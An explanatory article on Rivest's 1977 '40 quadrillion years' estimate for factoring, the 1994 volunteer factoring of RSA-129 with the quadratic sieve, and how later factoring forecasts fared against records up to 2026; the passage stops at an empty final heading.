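# The "forty quadrillion years" estimate for RSA-129 and its factoring in 1994

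## What Rivest estimated in 1977 and how Gardner reported it

RSA-129 is a 129-digit number, the product of two primes. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in August 1977 as a challenge to codebreakers. They had invented a cipher, known as RSA after their initials, that was safe only as long as nobody could find the two primes. Martin Gardner presented the challenge in his Scientific American article *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years to break*. He also reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take some 40 quadrillion (4 × 10^16) years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. About 600 volunteers found the two primes in April 1994, after some eight months of computing.

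Most people who have since quoted the estimate as one of the great failed predictions about computers leave out the conditions Rivest attached to it, which makes it hard to tell what failed.

### The cipher and the challenge

To make an RSA key, a user picks two large primes, p and q, at random and keeps them secret. The user then publishes their product, n, together with an exponent e. A product of exactly two primes, such as n, is called a semiprime. Anyone can send the user a message by writing it as a number smaller than n, raising that number to the power e, and sending the remainder after division by n. The recipient raises this remainder to another power, d, and divides by n again, which leaves the original message as the remainder. The exponent d must be a number for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), and anyone who knows p and q can compute it in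 moments.

The inventors' small example has p = 47 and q = 59, so n = 2773 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 2668. With e = 17, d is 157, because 17 × 157 = 2669, which is one more than 2668. The letters IT are written as 0920. To encrypt them, the sender divides 920^17 by 2773 and keeps the remainder, 948. To decrypt, the recipient divides 948^157 by 2773, which leaves 920 again. A schoolchild can factor 2773 and so find d. A computer can easily multiply two primes to get a 129-digit n, but it cannot easily factor the result. Nobody has proved that a codebreaker must factor n to read the message, but *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, the account by the team that factored RSA-129, notes that nobody had published a faster way.

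Gardner's column grew out of an April 1977 MIT memo, *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, in which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman set out the system. Gardner normally planned his columns several months ahead, but according to a note on an online copy of the column, *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years to break*, he made an exception to get this one into print.

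For the challenge, the MIT group turned an English sentence into digits (A = 01, B = 02 and so on, with 00 for a space), encrypted it with RSA-129 and the exponent 9007, and offered $100 to the first person to decode it. Factoring RSA-129 was the obvious way to do this, though the prize didn't require it. The group also signed the offer with their secret key. A reader who raised the printed signature to the power 9007 and took the remainder after dividing by RSA-129 got the words FIRST SOLVER WINS ONE HUNDRED DOLLARS.

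Rivest's letter to Gardner gave a closing date of 1 April 1982, but Gardner did not print it. Atkins and colleagues report that none of the parties remembered the date until the team had decoded the message in 1994.

### The letter and the column

In the same letter, according to Atkins and colleagues, Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number, the product of two 63-digit primes, would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best algorithm then known. He assumed a machine that could perform a billion modular multiplications a second. Each modular multiplication involves multiplying two 125-digit numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third.

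Gardner kept the two 63-digit primes and the best known algorithm, but he replaced the nanosecond machine with "the fastest of today's computers". He correctly noted that the product of the two primes may have 125 or 126 digits.

No computer in 1977 was nearly that fast. Even in 1994, Atkins and colleagues thought that Rivest's machine "still stretches the imagination" and that special-purpose hardware might just manage it. They estimated that a good workstation would need well over 15,000 years for 5 × 10^15 modular multiplications on 129-digit numbers, or nearly 100 microseconds for each, about 100,000 times slower than Rivest had assumed. Taken literally, then, the sentence in the column greatly overstates what the method could do on real machines. Even at a microsecond each, the multiplications in Rivest's estimate would take 40 quintillion years.

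Probably no one involved cared about a factor of a thousand. Gardner used the estimate to show how much harder it is to factor a number than to test whether it is prime. Testing a 130-digit number took at most about seven minutes on a PDP-10, a common research computer of the time. Elsewhere in the column he wrote that breaking a cipher of this kind would take a supercomputer "a few million years", which is also the figure in his title. He did not reconcile the two figures, which differ by a factor of around ten billion, but both gave readers the impression that breaking such a cipher was hopeless.

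Later retellings changed the estimate again by attaching it to RSA-129. Scientific American's *Record 232 digit number from cryptography challenge factored* says Rivest estimated 40 quadrillion years for the challenge "with the technology of the day", which gets both the number being factored and the machine wrong. Rivest's slides for an April 2026 MIT lecture, *On the growth of cryptography*, also put the 40 quadrillion years directly under the challenge as the estimated time to solve it. But the passage in Gardner's column is about a number three or four digits shorter and comes before the challenge number.

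This makes little difference to the size of the estimate. The smaller prime in RSA-129 turned out to be about 3.5 × 10^63, and the method Rivest probably had in mind would take a little under twice as long to find it as to find the largest 63-digit prime. The loss of the other conditions matters more, because a reader who doesn't know that the figure assumed a particular method and an imaginary machine will naturally take it for a prediction.

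### The missing zero

Rivest could not recall how he had arrived at his figure, so Atkins and colleagues tried to work backwards from it. At about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds a year, forty quadrillion years is about 1.3 × 10^24 seconds, which is enough time for 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications at a billion a second. This calculation does not explain why anyone in 1977 would have thought that so many were necessary.

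Their best guess starts from John Pollard's "rho" method, which was probably the fastest algorithm at the time with a published analysis of its running time. The method produces a sequence of numbers by a fixed rule, such as "square the last number, add 1, and keep the remainder on division by n". Dividing these numbers by the unknown prime p would leave only p possible remainders, so one must eventually come up a second time, after which the remainders repeat in a loop (a tail leading into a loop looks like the Greek letter ρ, hence the name). The first repeat comes after on the order of √p terms, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. When two terms leave the same remainder, their difference is a multiple of p. The codebreaker does not know p and cannot see this happen, but can keep computing the greatest common divisor of such differences and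 n, which is quick, until the result is p.

The square root is far smaller than the original number but still huge. Microsoft's *Pushing the boundaries of cryptography in a security vulnerability report* (2018) recounts how someone sent the company what looked like an efficient way to factor RSA keys. The mathematics was correct, but the method was inefficient because it came down to a search for a collision of this sort, which takes square-root time.

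On average, rho takes about 2√p iterations with two modular multiplications each, or 4√p multiplications in total. A 63-digit prime is at most about 10^63, so its square root is at most about 3.2 × 10^31, and four times that is 1.3 × 10^32. This is a tenth of the number implied by the letter. Atkins and colleagues suggest that Rivest used rho and miscounted the zeros, in which case he should have written 4 quadrillion years.

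The suggestion is a good one, because the two numbers have the same leading digits and differ by a factor of ten, which would be an odd coincidence if Rivest had used some other method. The inventors also knew Pollard's work. Their 1978 journal paper cites an algorithm of his whose running time grows as the fourth root of n, which for two primes of equal length is the same growth as √p, and Rivest lists rho among the functions of a prototype RSA chip that the three designed in 1980. Still, the suggestion is a reconstruction. Someone who estimated that the method takes 40√p multiplications, perhaps by allowing generously for the steps in between, would get the printed figure without making an error. Either number would have supported Gardner's argument.

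### Schroeppel's formula

A far bigger correction followed within months, and it came from the inventors. Their paper appeared in the journal Communications of the ACM in February 1978, in a version they had last revised on 1 September 1977, just after the column came out. The fastest factoring algorithm they knew of was now an unpublished one by Richard Schroeppel, the linear sieve. They put its cost for a number n at about

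exp(√(ln n · ln ln n))

steps, where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The important thing about this formula is how slowly it grows. With rho, every four digits added to a semiprime with two equal-sized primes multiply the work by ten. With Schroeppel's method, at around 125 digits, it takes about twelve.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman printed a table of estimated factoring times, assuming one microsecond per step. A 50-digit number would take 3.9 hours, a 75-digit number 104 days, a 100-digit number 74 years and a 200-digit number 3.8 billion years. The estimates reached quadrillions of years only at 300 digits. The three considered 80 digits moderately secure against the technology of the day, but recommended 200 as a margin against future developments.

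The table has no row for 125 or 129 digits, but the formula is easy to apply. For RSA-129, ln n is about 294.9 and ln ln n is about 5.69. Their product is about 1,677, its square root is 40.95, and exp(40.95) is about 6 × 10^17 steps. The times below are calculated from the letter, the recount by Atkins and colleagues, and the formula. Only the figures of 40 quadrillion and 4 quadrillion years appeared in print, either at the time or in the 1994 account.

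| Number and method | Steps | At 1 microsecond a step | At 1 nanosecond a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 digits, as implied by Rivest's letter | 1.3 × 10^33 | 40 quintillion years | 40 quadrillion years |
| 125 digits, rho as counted by Atkins and colleagues | 1.3 × 10^32 | 4 quintillion years | 4 quadrillion years |
| 125 digits, Schroeppel's formula | 3.4 × 10^17 | 11,000 years | 11 years |
| RSA-129, Schroeppel's formula | 6 × 10^17 | 19,000 years | 19 years |

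The estimated time to factor a number of the same length on the same imaginary machine had fallen from 40 quadrillion years to about 11 years. It fell only because the "best algorithm known" was a different one by the time the paper came out.

The small figures are no more trustworthy than the large one. The full expression for the running time is exp((1 + o(1))√(ln n · ln ln n)), where the o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows without limit but is neither zero nor constant for the numbers that people factor. Atkins and colleagues warn that dropping this term and reading the result as a count of operations "hardly makes sense". They also object that the 1978 table covers only the first stage of the algorithm. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman left out the second stage, solving a very large system of equations, because they thought it trivial by comparison, but it was not trivial for the larger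 numbers in the table. With the techniques of 1978, that stage would have made the exponent about 1.4 times as large. Mathematicians only later learned how to exploit the fact that nearly all the entries in the system are zero. The rows of the table are also only roughly comparable, because a step in a sieve is a different operation from a multiplication of two 125-digit numbers. These problems come nowhere near explaining a gap of fifteen powers of ten, but "19 years" could easily be wrong by a large factor.

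Those 19 years are running time on a machine that nobody had built, so their closeness to the 17 calendar years that passed before RSA-129 was factored is a coincidence. For most of those 17 years, nobody was working on the number.

### A running time, a forecast and a prize

Rivest sent Gardner an estimate of how long a particular method would take on a particular machine. Such an estimate can be wrong only if someone miscounted, and Rivest probably did, by a factor of ten. The volunteers who factored RSA-129 in 1994 did not show this, because they used a different method on different machines. Running rho on the nanosecond machine would still take quadrillions of years to factor a 125-digit product of two 63-digit primes.

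A forecast of when, or whether, anyone will factor the number by any method is a different kind of claim. To turn Rivest's figure into such a forecast, one has to assume that nobody will find a much better method, and the figure is no evidence for that. Gardner made this assumption when he called factoring such numbers a practical impossibility "in any foreseeable future". The inventors made it more carefully. Gardner reported that they had no proof that a fast algorithm would not be discovered, but considered the possibility "extremely remote". In April 1994, the month the message was recovered, Shamir told Atkins and colleagues that the three had felt confident it would "never be recovered". He was recalling what they had thought seventeen years earlier, but his account agrees with what Gardner had printed. The number theorist Richard Guy had similarly written in 1976 that he would be surprised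 if anyone regularly factored ordinary 80-digit numbers before the end of the century.

This forecast is the part that failed, and it never included a number of years. Later accounts added one. Scientific American reported the factoring in 1994 under the headline "Forty Quadrillion Years Early", which is listed among the references in J Wiki's *Essays/RSA Challenge*. Brady Haran, who makes the Numberphile videos, sums up the story similarly: "He was wrong. It took 17 years."

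John D. Cook, in *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article*, sees a tension between the estimate and the $100 stake, as if Rivest had thought the message safe forever against existing methods but would bet only $100 that no better ones would be found. The forgotten closing date makes the bet look even more timid, since under the letter's terms the inventors were risking their money for less than five years. But they may have meant the $100 as a prize rather than a bet, an inexpensive way to get readers of a magazine full of mathematical puzzles to try to break the cipher. In their 1978 paper they wrote that nobody knew how to prove a cipher secure, that the only available test was to see whether anyone could break it, and that readers should try.

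## How RSA-129 was factored and what closed the gap

The team that took up the challenge in 1993 used the quadratic sieve, a factoring method that Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. It collects a very large number of easy factorizations of other numbers and combines them to factor n, rather than searching directly for an unknown prime as Pollard's rho method does.

### Factoring with squares

A difference of two squares can be written as a product: a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest in which he had five minutes to factor 8051 and didn't see that it equals 90² − 7², or 83 × 97. This method is quick only when the two factors are close together. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik noticed that a² − b² can be any multiple of n, the number to be factored. Then a² and b² leave the same remainder on division by n, written a² ≡ b² (mod n), and n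 divides (a − b)(a + b). Unless n divides one of the brackets, each bracket shares a factor with n, which can be found by computing the greatest common divisor of the bracket and n.

Pomerance (2008), in *Smooth numbers and the quadratic sieve*, works through the example n = 1649. The first three squares above 1649 are:

- 41² = 1681, which leaves 32
- 42² = 1764, which leaves 115
- 43² = 1849, which leaves 200

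None of these remainders is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80², so (41 × 43)² leaves the same remainder as 80². The product 41 × 43 = 1763 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² ≡ 80² (mod 1649). The greatest common divisor of 114 − 80 = 34 and 1649 is 17, which gives 1649 = 17 × 97. Finding a single remainder that is a square would have required going on to 57².

John Brillhart and Michael Morrison found a systematic way to find such products when the numbers are large. The codebreaker fixes a list of small primes, called the factor base, and keeps only the remainders that split completely into primes on the list. With the list 2, 3, 5, the codebreaker keeps 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5² but discards 115 = 5 × 23. A number is a square exactly when all the exponents in its factorization are even, so the codebreaker records each remainder as a row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 wherever the exponent is odd.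 A set of remainders multiplies to a square if its rows add up to an even number in every column. Once there are more rows than columns, such a set must exist, and the codebreaker can find it with linear algebra. A longer list of primes makes usable remainders more common, but the codebreaker then needs more of them and has a larger table to solve.

In the 1970s most people who factored large numbers used Brillhart and Morrison's continued fraction method, which produces small remainders but has to test each one separately, and most of the tests fail. Pomerance improved on this by testing them in bulk. In the sequence x² − n, the multiples of any prime come at regular intervals. In the example, 5 divides the remainders at x = 42 and 43, so it also divides those at 47 and 48, at 52 and 53, and so on. A computer can step along the sequence marking these places, do the same for every other prime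 on the list, and pick out the places with enough marks. This takes little more time per remainder than reading it.

The continued fraction method has an estimated running time of exp(√2 · √(ln n · ln ln n)). The quadratic sieve removes the √2, which leaves the same expression that Rivest and colleagues printed in 1978 for Schroeppel's linear sieve. According to Pomerance, this change and some practical advantages doubled the length of the numbers that people could factor.

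One of those advantages was that the work divides easily, since each computer can sieve its own set of quadratic polynomials without communicating with the others. Lenstra (2000) points out in *Integer Factoring* that the organisers can check every result and do not depend on any particular one, so they need not trust the contributors. Arjen Lenstra and Mark Manasse had used this approach in 1988 to factor a 100-digit number over the Internet.

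### Eight months of borrowed computers

Lenstra, who worked at Bellcore, a telephone research company, organised the attack on RSA-129 with Derek Atkins of MIT, Michael Graff of Iowa State University and Paul Leyland of Oxford University. They posted their call for volunteers to mailing lists and newsgroups between 19 and 24 August 1993. About 600 people responded, from more than 20 countries according to *RSA-129* (Atkins, 1994). They ran the program on some 1,600 machines, mostly at night and at weekends. The machines ranged from slow PCs to Cray supercomputers, and an American company got the program to run on two fax machines. Leonard Adleman, one of the three who had set the challenge, and a colleague did 0.069 per cent of the work, according to the published list of contributors.

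The factor base had 524,339 entries: −1, which allows for negative remainders, and 524,338 primes up to about 16.3 million. A somewhat longer list would have reduced the computation in theory, but the program already took 10.5 megabytes of memory, and many machines on the Internet had 8 or less. The team therefore wrote a second version that fitted into 6.5 megabytes. It ran at less than half the speed, but it allowed machines with less memory to contribute.

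Each usable factorization is called a relation. The program also kept near misses, which had one or two primes of up to about a billion left over. If two near misses have the same leftover prime, their product contains its square, which does no harm. After less than 220 days the team had 8,424,486 relations, of which 112,011 were complete. The near misses combined into another 457,455 usable rows, for a total of 569,466, comfortably more than the number of columns. Lenstra estimates that near misses make the sieving five or six times faster.

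About one relation in ten thousand arrived damaged or otherwise unusable, and some belonged to a different factoring project. In early January 1994, a disk overflow corrupted about three weeks of data, which the team recovered from the daily files.

Atkins sent the data to Lenstra on tape by overnight mail. The team reduced the table to 188,614 rows by 188,160 columns, and a MasPar computer with 16,384 processors solved it in 45 hours. A single wrong bit could have made the result worthless, so the team had planted 268 false solutions in the table as a check, and all of them appeared when expected. The computation also produced 205 real solutions, each with an even chance of giving only the useless answer RSA-129 = 1 × RSA-129. The first three gave that answer, but on 2 April 1994 the fourth gave a 64-digit prime and a 65-digit prime, which made it possible to decrypt the message "THE MAGIC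 WORDS ARE SQUEAMISH OSSIFRAGE".

Atkins and colleagues estimated that the sieving took 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is the work that a computer executing a million instructions a second does in a year. They admitted to some "energetic handwaving" in this estimate, because a sieve spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, and a processor's rated speed is a poor measure of how fast it does that. The same job came to nearly 6,000 MIPS-years on one DEC workstation and only 1,700 on an old Sun.

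### The team's own forecasting error

Before they began, the four organisers estimated from earlier factorizations that they would need about 8 million relations. During the run they sent the volunteers a new estimate every month, based on how quickly the near misses were combining. The number of matching pairs in a collection should grow roughly as the square of its size, so they used a quadratic curve, which fitted well at first. But by late December 1993 the curve pointed to more than 13 million relations. Collecting that many would have taken several extra months, with too little disk space and volunteers who might lose interest.

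In January they noticed that the combinations were growing faster than any quadratic. A quartic (fourth-power) curve fitted much better, and in early February it gave a forecast of 8.15 million, close to the roughly 8.2 million they needed. They had no theory to explain the quartic, and the pattern of the small remaining errors suggested that it was not the true curve either. The quadratic probably failed because near misses with two leftover primes can also join up in longer chains, which a count of matching pairs leaves out.

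Four experts who knew the method, the machines and half the results still had an estimate that was wrong by about 60 per cent for a few weeks. Because new data came in every day, they found the mistake before they had passed the alarming figure on to the volunteers. Rivest's estimate had no such check, since nobody was going to run the computation it described.

### Method, machine speed and number of machines

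Atkins and colleagues rate Rivest's imaginary machine at about 3 million MIPS. Janeba (1994), in *Factoring Challenge Conquered*, equates the project's computing power with about 750 ten-MIPS computers running for eight months, or 7,500 MIPS in all. The imaginary machine was therefore some 400 times as powerful as the project's 1,600 real machines combined, and with reasonably fast memory it could have factored RSA-129 by the quadratic sieve in less than a day. Better methods account for the whole gap between the estimate as Rivest stated it and the time the factoring took.

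A MIPS rating for a machine that never existed is a rough guide at best, and Atkins and colleagues also make a comparison that doesn't need one. It uses the elliptic curve method, which Arjen Lenstra's brother Hendrik discovered in 1985. Like rho, this method searches for a single prime factor, and its work can be counted in modular multiplications, the unit Rivest used in his letter. It would have a fair chance of finding the 64-digit prime after 5 × 10^15 multiplications. Those would take two months on Rivest's machine, which is 240 quadrillion times faster than his estimate. The team attributes this improvement "solely" to better methods, but if Rivest did miscount his zeros, a factor of ten comes from correcting that mistake.

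Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories who had contributed nearly half a per cent of the relations himself, divided the credit much more evenly between better methods and more computing. In a 1995 article for RSA Laboratories' *CryptoBytes*, he started from about 1974, when specialists could factor a 45-digit number with roughly 0.001 MIPS-years of computing. RSA-129 took 5 × 10^6 times as much, and would have taken 6 × 10^11 times as much with the continued fraction method. The better method therefore saved a factor of about 120,000, or five powers of ten, while the extra computing supplied nearly seven, making the two contributions comparable on a logarithmic scale.

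Most of the extra computing came from running more machines for longer, not from faster machines. Odlyzko reports that a factorization in the early 1970s usually took about an hour on one mainframe rated at 1 to 10 MIPS. The RSA-129 project ran 1,600 machines for over 5,000 hours, and they averaged about 5 MIPS each after allowing for the hours when their owners were using them. Progress in chips still mattered, because it had put computers as powerful as those mainframes on thousands of desks, where they sat idle at night.

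Part of the increase came from a greater willingness to spend computer time. Factoring was unfashionable in 1974, and few people cared about records. By Odlyzko's running-time formula, a full year on the same mainframe would have taken the continued fraction method from 45 digits to nearly 70, still far short of 129. His "hardware" share therefore includes a good deal of this willingness.

The two baselines disagree partly because Rivest fixed the speed of the machine, so that only the method could change, and partly because they start from very different methods. Rho was a poor choice for a number like RSA-129 even in 1977. Morrison and Brillhart had used continued fractions to factor a 39-digit number in 1970 and published the method in 1975. If Odlyzko's figures are extended to Rivest's machine, continued fractions would have needed about 200 years to factor RSA-129. This extrapolates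 across 84 digits and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even 2,000 years is far less than 40 quadrillion.

| Method | Dates from | Time on Rivest's imaginary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rho, as in Rivest's letter (125 digits) | 1975 | 40 quadrillion years |
| Rho, with the zeros recounted (125 digits) | 1975 | 4 quadrillion years |
| Continued fractions (RSA-129) | 1970 | about 200 years |
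| Elliptic curves (RSA-129) | 1985 | two months |
| Quadratic sieve (RSA-129) | 1981 | less than a day |

The top and bottom entries in the table differ by a factor of about 10^19. About fourteen of those nineteen powers of ten separate rho from continued fractions, a faster method that was already available before Gardner's column appeared. Rivest may have passed over it because nobody had published an analysis of its running time. Schroeppel was working one out in private correspondence in the late 1970s, and Pomerance remarks that other estimates from around that time were more modest. Discoveries made after 1977 account for the other five powers of ten, the same five that Odlyzko credits to better methods.

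### The 1978 formula and the actual cost

The formula that Rivest and colleagues published in 1978 gives about 6 × 10^17 steps for RSA-129. The volunteers used 5,000 MIPS-years, or about 1.6 × 10^17 instructions. Although the formula was for a different sieve, its result was within a factor of four of the number of instructions used.

Atkins and colleagues thought the 1978 table had no significant digits, but they trusted the formula to show how quickly the work grows with the size of the number. A 116-digit number had taken 400 MIPS-years to factor. From that, the formula predicted 950 for a 120-digit number, which actually took 825. Extended from there to RSA-129, it gave 4,200, near the bottom of their range of 4,000 to 6,000, so this part of the agreement is not luck.

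The formula's match with the absolute amount of work is mostly coincidence. When the two primes are about equally long, the same formula applies to the elliptic curve method and the quadratic sieve, yet Atkins and colleagues estimate that the elliptic curve method would have needed more than half a million MIPS-years on ordinary computers, about a hundred times what the sieve took. The formula also doesn't account for programming improvements. Without the near misses, the sieve would have needed five or six times as much work, and the 1978 figure would have been slightly too low instead of too high.

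The match also depended on when the volunteers started. By 1995 the number field sieve, whose running time follows a different formula, could have factored RSA-129 in about 1,000 MIPS-years, by Odlyzko's estimate. Had the volunteers used it, the 1978 figure would have been nearly twenty times too high.

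## How other factoring forecasts turned out

In 1874 the English economist and logician W. Stanley Jevons conjectured that nobody but he would ever know the two factors of 8,616,460,799. Bancroft Brown found them, 89,681 and 96,079, around 1925, and others may have done so earlier. They can be found without a computer because Jevons had multiplied two primes that lie fairly close together, so the old difference-of-squares method works well. It starts at 92,825, just above the square root of the number, and succeeds on the 56th try, because 92,880² − 8,616,460,799 = 3,199².

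Andrew Odlyzko collected this conjecture and three later estimates, including Rivest's, in his 1995 article for RSA Laboratories. John Brillhart and John Selfridge wrote in 1967 that trying to factor numbers of 25 or more digits would generally bring "nothing but frustration", even with modern computers. Three years later, Brillhart and Morrison factored their 39-digit number with continued fractions. Richard Guy's 80-digit forecast of 1976 also proved too low, as the record rose from 71 digits in 1984 to 100 in 1988. Odlyzko concluded that such estimates had "uniformly" been too low, mainly because nobody had foreseen the better algorithms and partly because computing power had grown faster than expected.

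Jevons and Guy forecast when numbers would be factored. Brillhart and Selfridge described what the methods and machines of 1967 could do, which is closer to a running-time estimate, and they may well have been right about that.

### Rivest's price list

By 1990 Rivest was asking how long a number a codebreaker could factor in a given year with a given sum of money. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, reprints his answers:

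| Year | Low | Average | High | Longest number factored publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 405 bits (122 digits) | 542 bits (163 digits) | 1,399 bits (421 digits) | 426 bits (129 digits) |
| 2000 | 422 | 572 | 1,512 | 512 |
| 2005 | 439 | 602 | 1,628 | 663 |
| 2010 | 455 | 631 | 1,754 | 768 |
| 2015 | 472 | 661 | 1,884 | 768 |
| 2020 | 489 bits (147 digits) | 677 bits (204 digits) | 2,017 bits (607 digits) | 829 bits (250 digits) |

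The low column assumes $25,000, the quadratic sieve, and computers that improve by 20 per cent a year. The average column assumes $25 million, the number field sieve, and improvement of 33 per cent a year.

The number field sieve has produced every record since 1996. Like the quadratic sieve, it looks for numbers that split completely into small primes. In the quadratic sieve those numbers are at least half as long as n. The number field sieve looks instead for pairs of much shorter numbers that both split, and it gets them from two polynomials with a common root m modulo n. In the simplest version the codebreaker chooses m, writes n in base m, and uses the digits as the coefficients of one polynomial. The other is x − m. The running time is about

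exp(1.923 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

which grows more slowly than the quadratic sieve's. At the length of the latest records, it takes about 24 extra digits to multiply the work by ten.

A faster variant, the special number field sieve, works on numbers with a simple algebraic form, such as 2^1039 − 1, because they allow polynomials with tiny coefficients. RSA keys have no such form. In his high column, Rivest assumes that someone will find a way to factor arbitrary numbers at the special sieve's speed. He also assumes a budget of $25 billion and computers that improve by 45 per cent a year.

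These running-time estimates each have a price attached, so public records test them fairly only if one also considers what each record cost. Schneier called the estimates "much too optimistic" about the safety of keys, and he was right about the average column. A German team passed that column's forecast in 2005 with a cluster of 80 processors, which cost far less than $25 million. Schneier reports in *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) that factoring the 829-bit RSA-250 that year took about 2,700 core-years. A core-year is a year's work by one processor core, and at typical rental prices 2,700 of them cost something like a million dollars. By the formula above, RSA-250 took about 100 times as much work as the 677-bit number in Rivest's table would. One reason the forecasts missed is that they assumed computer speed would grow by 33 per cent a year, which gives a factor of 72 over fifteen years, while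 doubling every eighteen months gives a factor of about a thousand.

The low column was much more accurate. Christoph Heinrichs and Fabian Januszewski report in *cuda-mpqs* (2026) that they factored a 512-bit number with the quadratic sieve in July 2026, using about 700 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. That is a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Rivest's column, extended to 2026, gives about 510 bits for $25,000. With the method held fixed, his cost estimate was too high by perhaps a factor of ten after 36 years.

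The forecasts in the high column were instead too high, because they assumed a method that nobody found. By extrapolation from the cost of the 2026 records, $25 billion would now be enough to factor a number of roughly 1,300 bits, not the forecast 2,017.

### Forecasts that allowed for surprises

Odlyzko's list led him to allow for better algorithms in his own projections. He first estimated what the 1995 number field sieve could do on the computers he expected, and found that a small group secretly using an organisation's machines might factor a 768-bit number in 2004. But he thought it "extremely imprudent" to assume that the method would stay the same, so he supposed that better algorithms would continue to contribute about as much as extra computing. This raised his figures to 1,024 bits in 2004 and 1,500 or more in 2014. He asked readers to treat these as possible developments, not firm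 forecasts.

Schneier observed that the length of the numbers people could factor doubled every decade, and his table of "long-range factoring predictions" runs from 1,024 bits in 1995 to 2,048 in 2005, 4,096 in 2015 and 8,192 in 2025. The 1995 entry was already more than twice the public record, so he must have included a safety margin. The doubling fitted the past reasonably well, as the record rose from 20 digits in 1964 to 45, 71 and 129 at ten-year intervals. By Odlyzko's estimates, however, going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits with the number field sieve multiplies the work by a billion. Chips that double in speed every eighteen months become about a hundred times faster in a decade, so better methods or more machines would have had to supply the remaining factor of ten million. Schneier himself had little faith in the table, and wrote that he had "just proved my own foolishness by making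 predictions".

Richard Brent, a computer scientist then at Oxford, took the shape of the formula into account. If computing power grows exponentially and people use the number field sieve, the cube root of the number of digits should rise roughly in a straight line. Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, fitted such a line to the records from 1964 to 2000:

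year = 13.24 × (digits)^(1/3) + 1928.6

His line gave 2018 as the year a 1,024-bit (309-digit) number would be factored, a result he offered "for what it is worth". The same line gives about the start of 2010 for 768 bits. He also said 1,024-bit keys should stay secure for at least fifteen years, barring a completely new algorithm or a practical quantum computer.

In the table below, "too low" means that people factored longer numbers, or did so sooner or more cheaply, than the forecast implied.

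| Forecast | Kind | What it put forward | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevons, 1874 | Date | Nobody else would ever factor his 10-digit number | Brown did, around 1925 | Too low |
| Brillhart and Selfridge, 1967 | Running time, without a figure | 25 digits or more generally hopeless | 39 digits in 1970 | Too low |
| Guy, 1976 | Date | 80 digits not routine before 2000 | 100 digits in 1988 | Too low |
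| Rivest, 1990, low | Running time for $25,000 | 489 bits in 2020 | 512 bits in 2026 for a few thousand dollars | Slightly too low |
| Rivest, 1990, average | Running time for $25 million | 677 bits in 2020 | 829 bits in 2020 for about $1 million | Too low |
| Rivest, 1990, high | Running time for $25 billion, with a method not yet found | 2,017 bits in 2020 | About 1,300 bits in 2026, by extrapolation | Too high |
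| Odlyzko, 1995 | Running time | 30,000 MIPS-years for 512 bits | 8,000 MIPS-years in 1999 | Too low, by a factor of four in cost |
| Odlyzko, 1995 | Date, offered as a possibility | 1,024 bits by 2004, 1,500 or more by 2014 | 576 bits by 2004, 768 by 2014 | Too high |
| Schneier, 1996 | Date | 2,048 bits in 2005, 4,096 in 2015, 8,192 in 2025 | 663, 768 and 829 bits | Too high |
| Brent, 2000 | Date, from a fitted line | 768 bits in 2010, 1,024 in 2018 | 768 bits in December 2009, 1,024 not yet | Right, then too high |

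### Why the records fell behind

Brent's line stayed accurate for almost ten years. It gives 2006 for factoring a 200-digit number, which a team did in May 2005, and its date for RSA-768 was within weeks of the actual one. Later records came more slowly than the line predicted, and its date for RSA-250, 2012, was eight years too early.

Brent had also calculated a slower rate of three to four digits a year, assuming faster chips but no improvement in algorithms. Starting from the 155-digit record of August 1999, this rate gives 236 to 263 digits by September 2026, when the record reached 270. This projection came closest over the whole period, even though algorithms did improve. Brent reports that a better way of choosing the polynomials made the sieve more than ten times as efficient for numbers of 140 to 155 digits. This helps explain why the 512-bit factorization took only about a quarter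 of the work Odlyzko had estimated.

However, nobody found a replacement for the number field sieve, and the refinements became smaller. The team that factored the 795-bit RSA-240 in 2019 estimated that its algorithms were three to four times faster than those used for RSA-768 ten years earlier. Newer processors added only a factor of 1.25 to 1.67. Odlyzko had allowed for a factor of roughly a hundred per decade from better algorithms and the same from faster hardware.

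He also expected people to use far more computers than they did. He thought an open project in 2004 could borrow a thousandth of the world's computing power for a year, or about two million machines. RSA-768 took less than 2,000 core-years. The team that factored the 200-digit number in 2005 used 80 processors as fast as those cores. A couple of thousand of them could probably have factored a 768-bit number in about a year, but nobody assembled that many. A published record is therefore only a lower limit on what was possible, and some of the forecasts scored "too high" would have been closer if anyone had spent the money.

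The 512-bit record of August 1999 shows this gap between what people could factor and what they had factored. According to the press release that Hirschfeld (1999) circulated in *RSA-155 factored last weekend*, the record came much earlier than expected, and numbers of this size protected 95 per cent of electronic commerce. But four years earlier, Odlyzko had written that the machines at one company, Silicon Graphics, could already factor such a number in about half a year.

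Factoring numbers with a special form caused false alarms about RSA keys. In 2007 a team used the special number field sieve to factor a 307-digit number, and Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) reported that researchers were "closing in" on 1,024-bit keys. The number was about as long as such a key, but by Odlyzko's 1995 estimates, factoring a 1,024-bit number without a special form takes ten thousand times as much work.

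Odlyzko also made one forecast that was too cautious, about a number of a special form. He thought that the special number field sieve might factor 2^1024 + 1 by 2000, using some 30 million MIPS-years. Brent completed the factorization in 1995 with about 240 MIPS-years, using the elliptic curve method to find a 40-digit prime factor. The prime factors of a properly made RSA key are all longer than that.

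### The records of 2026

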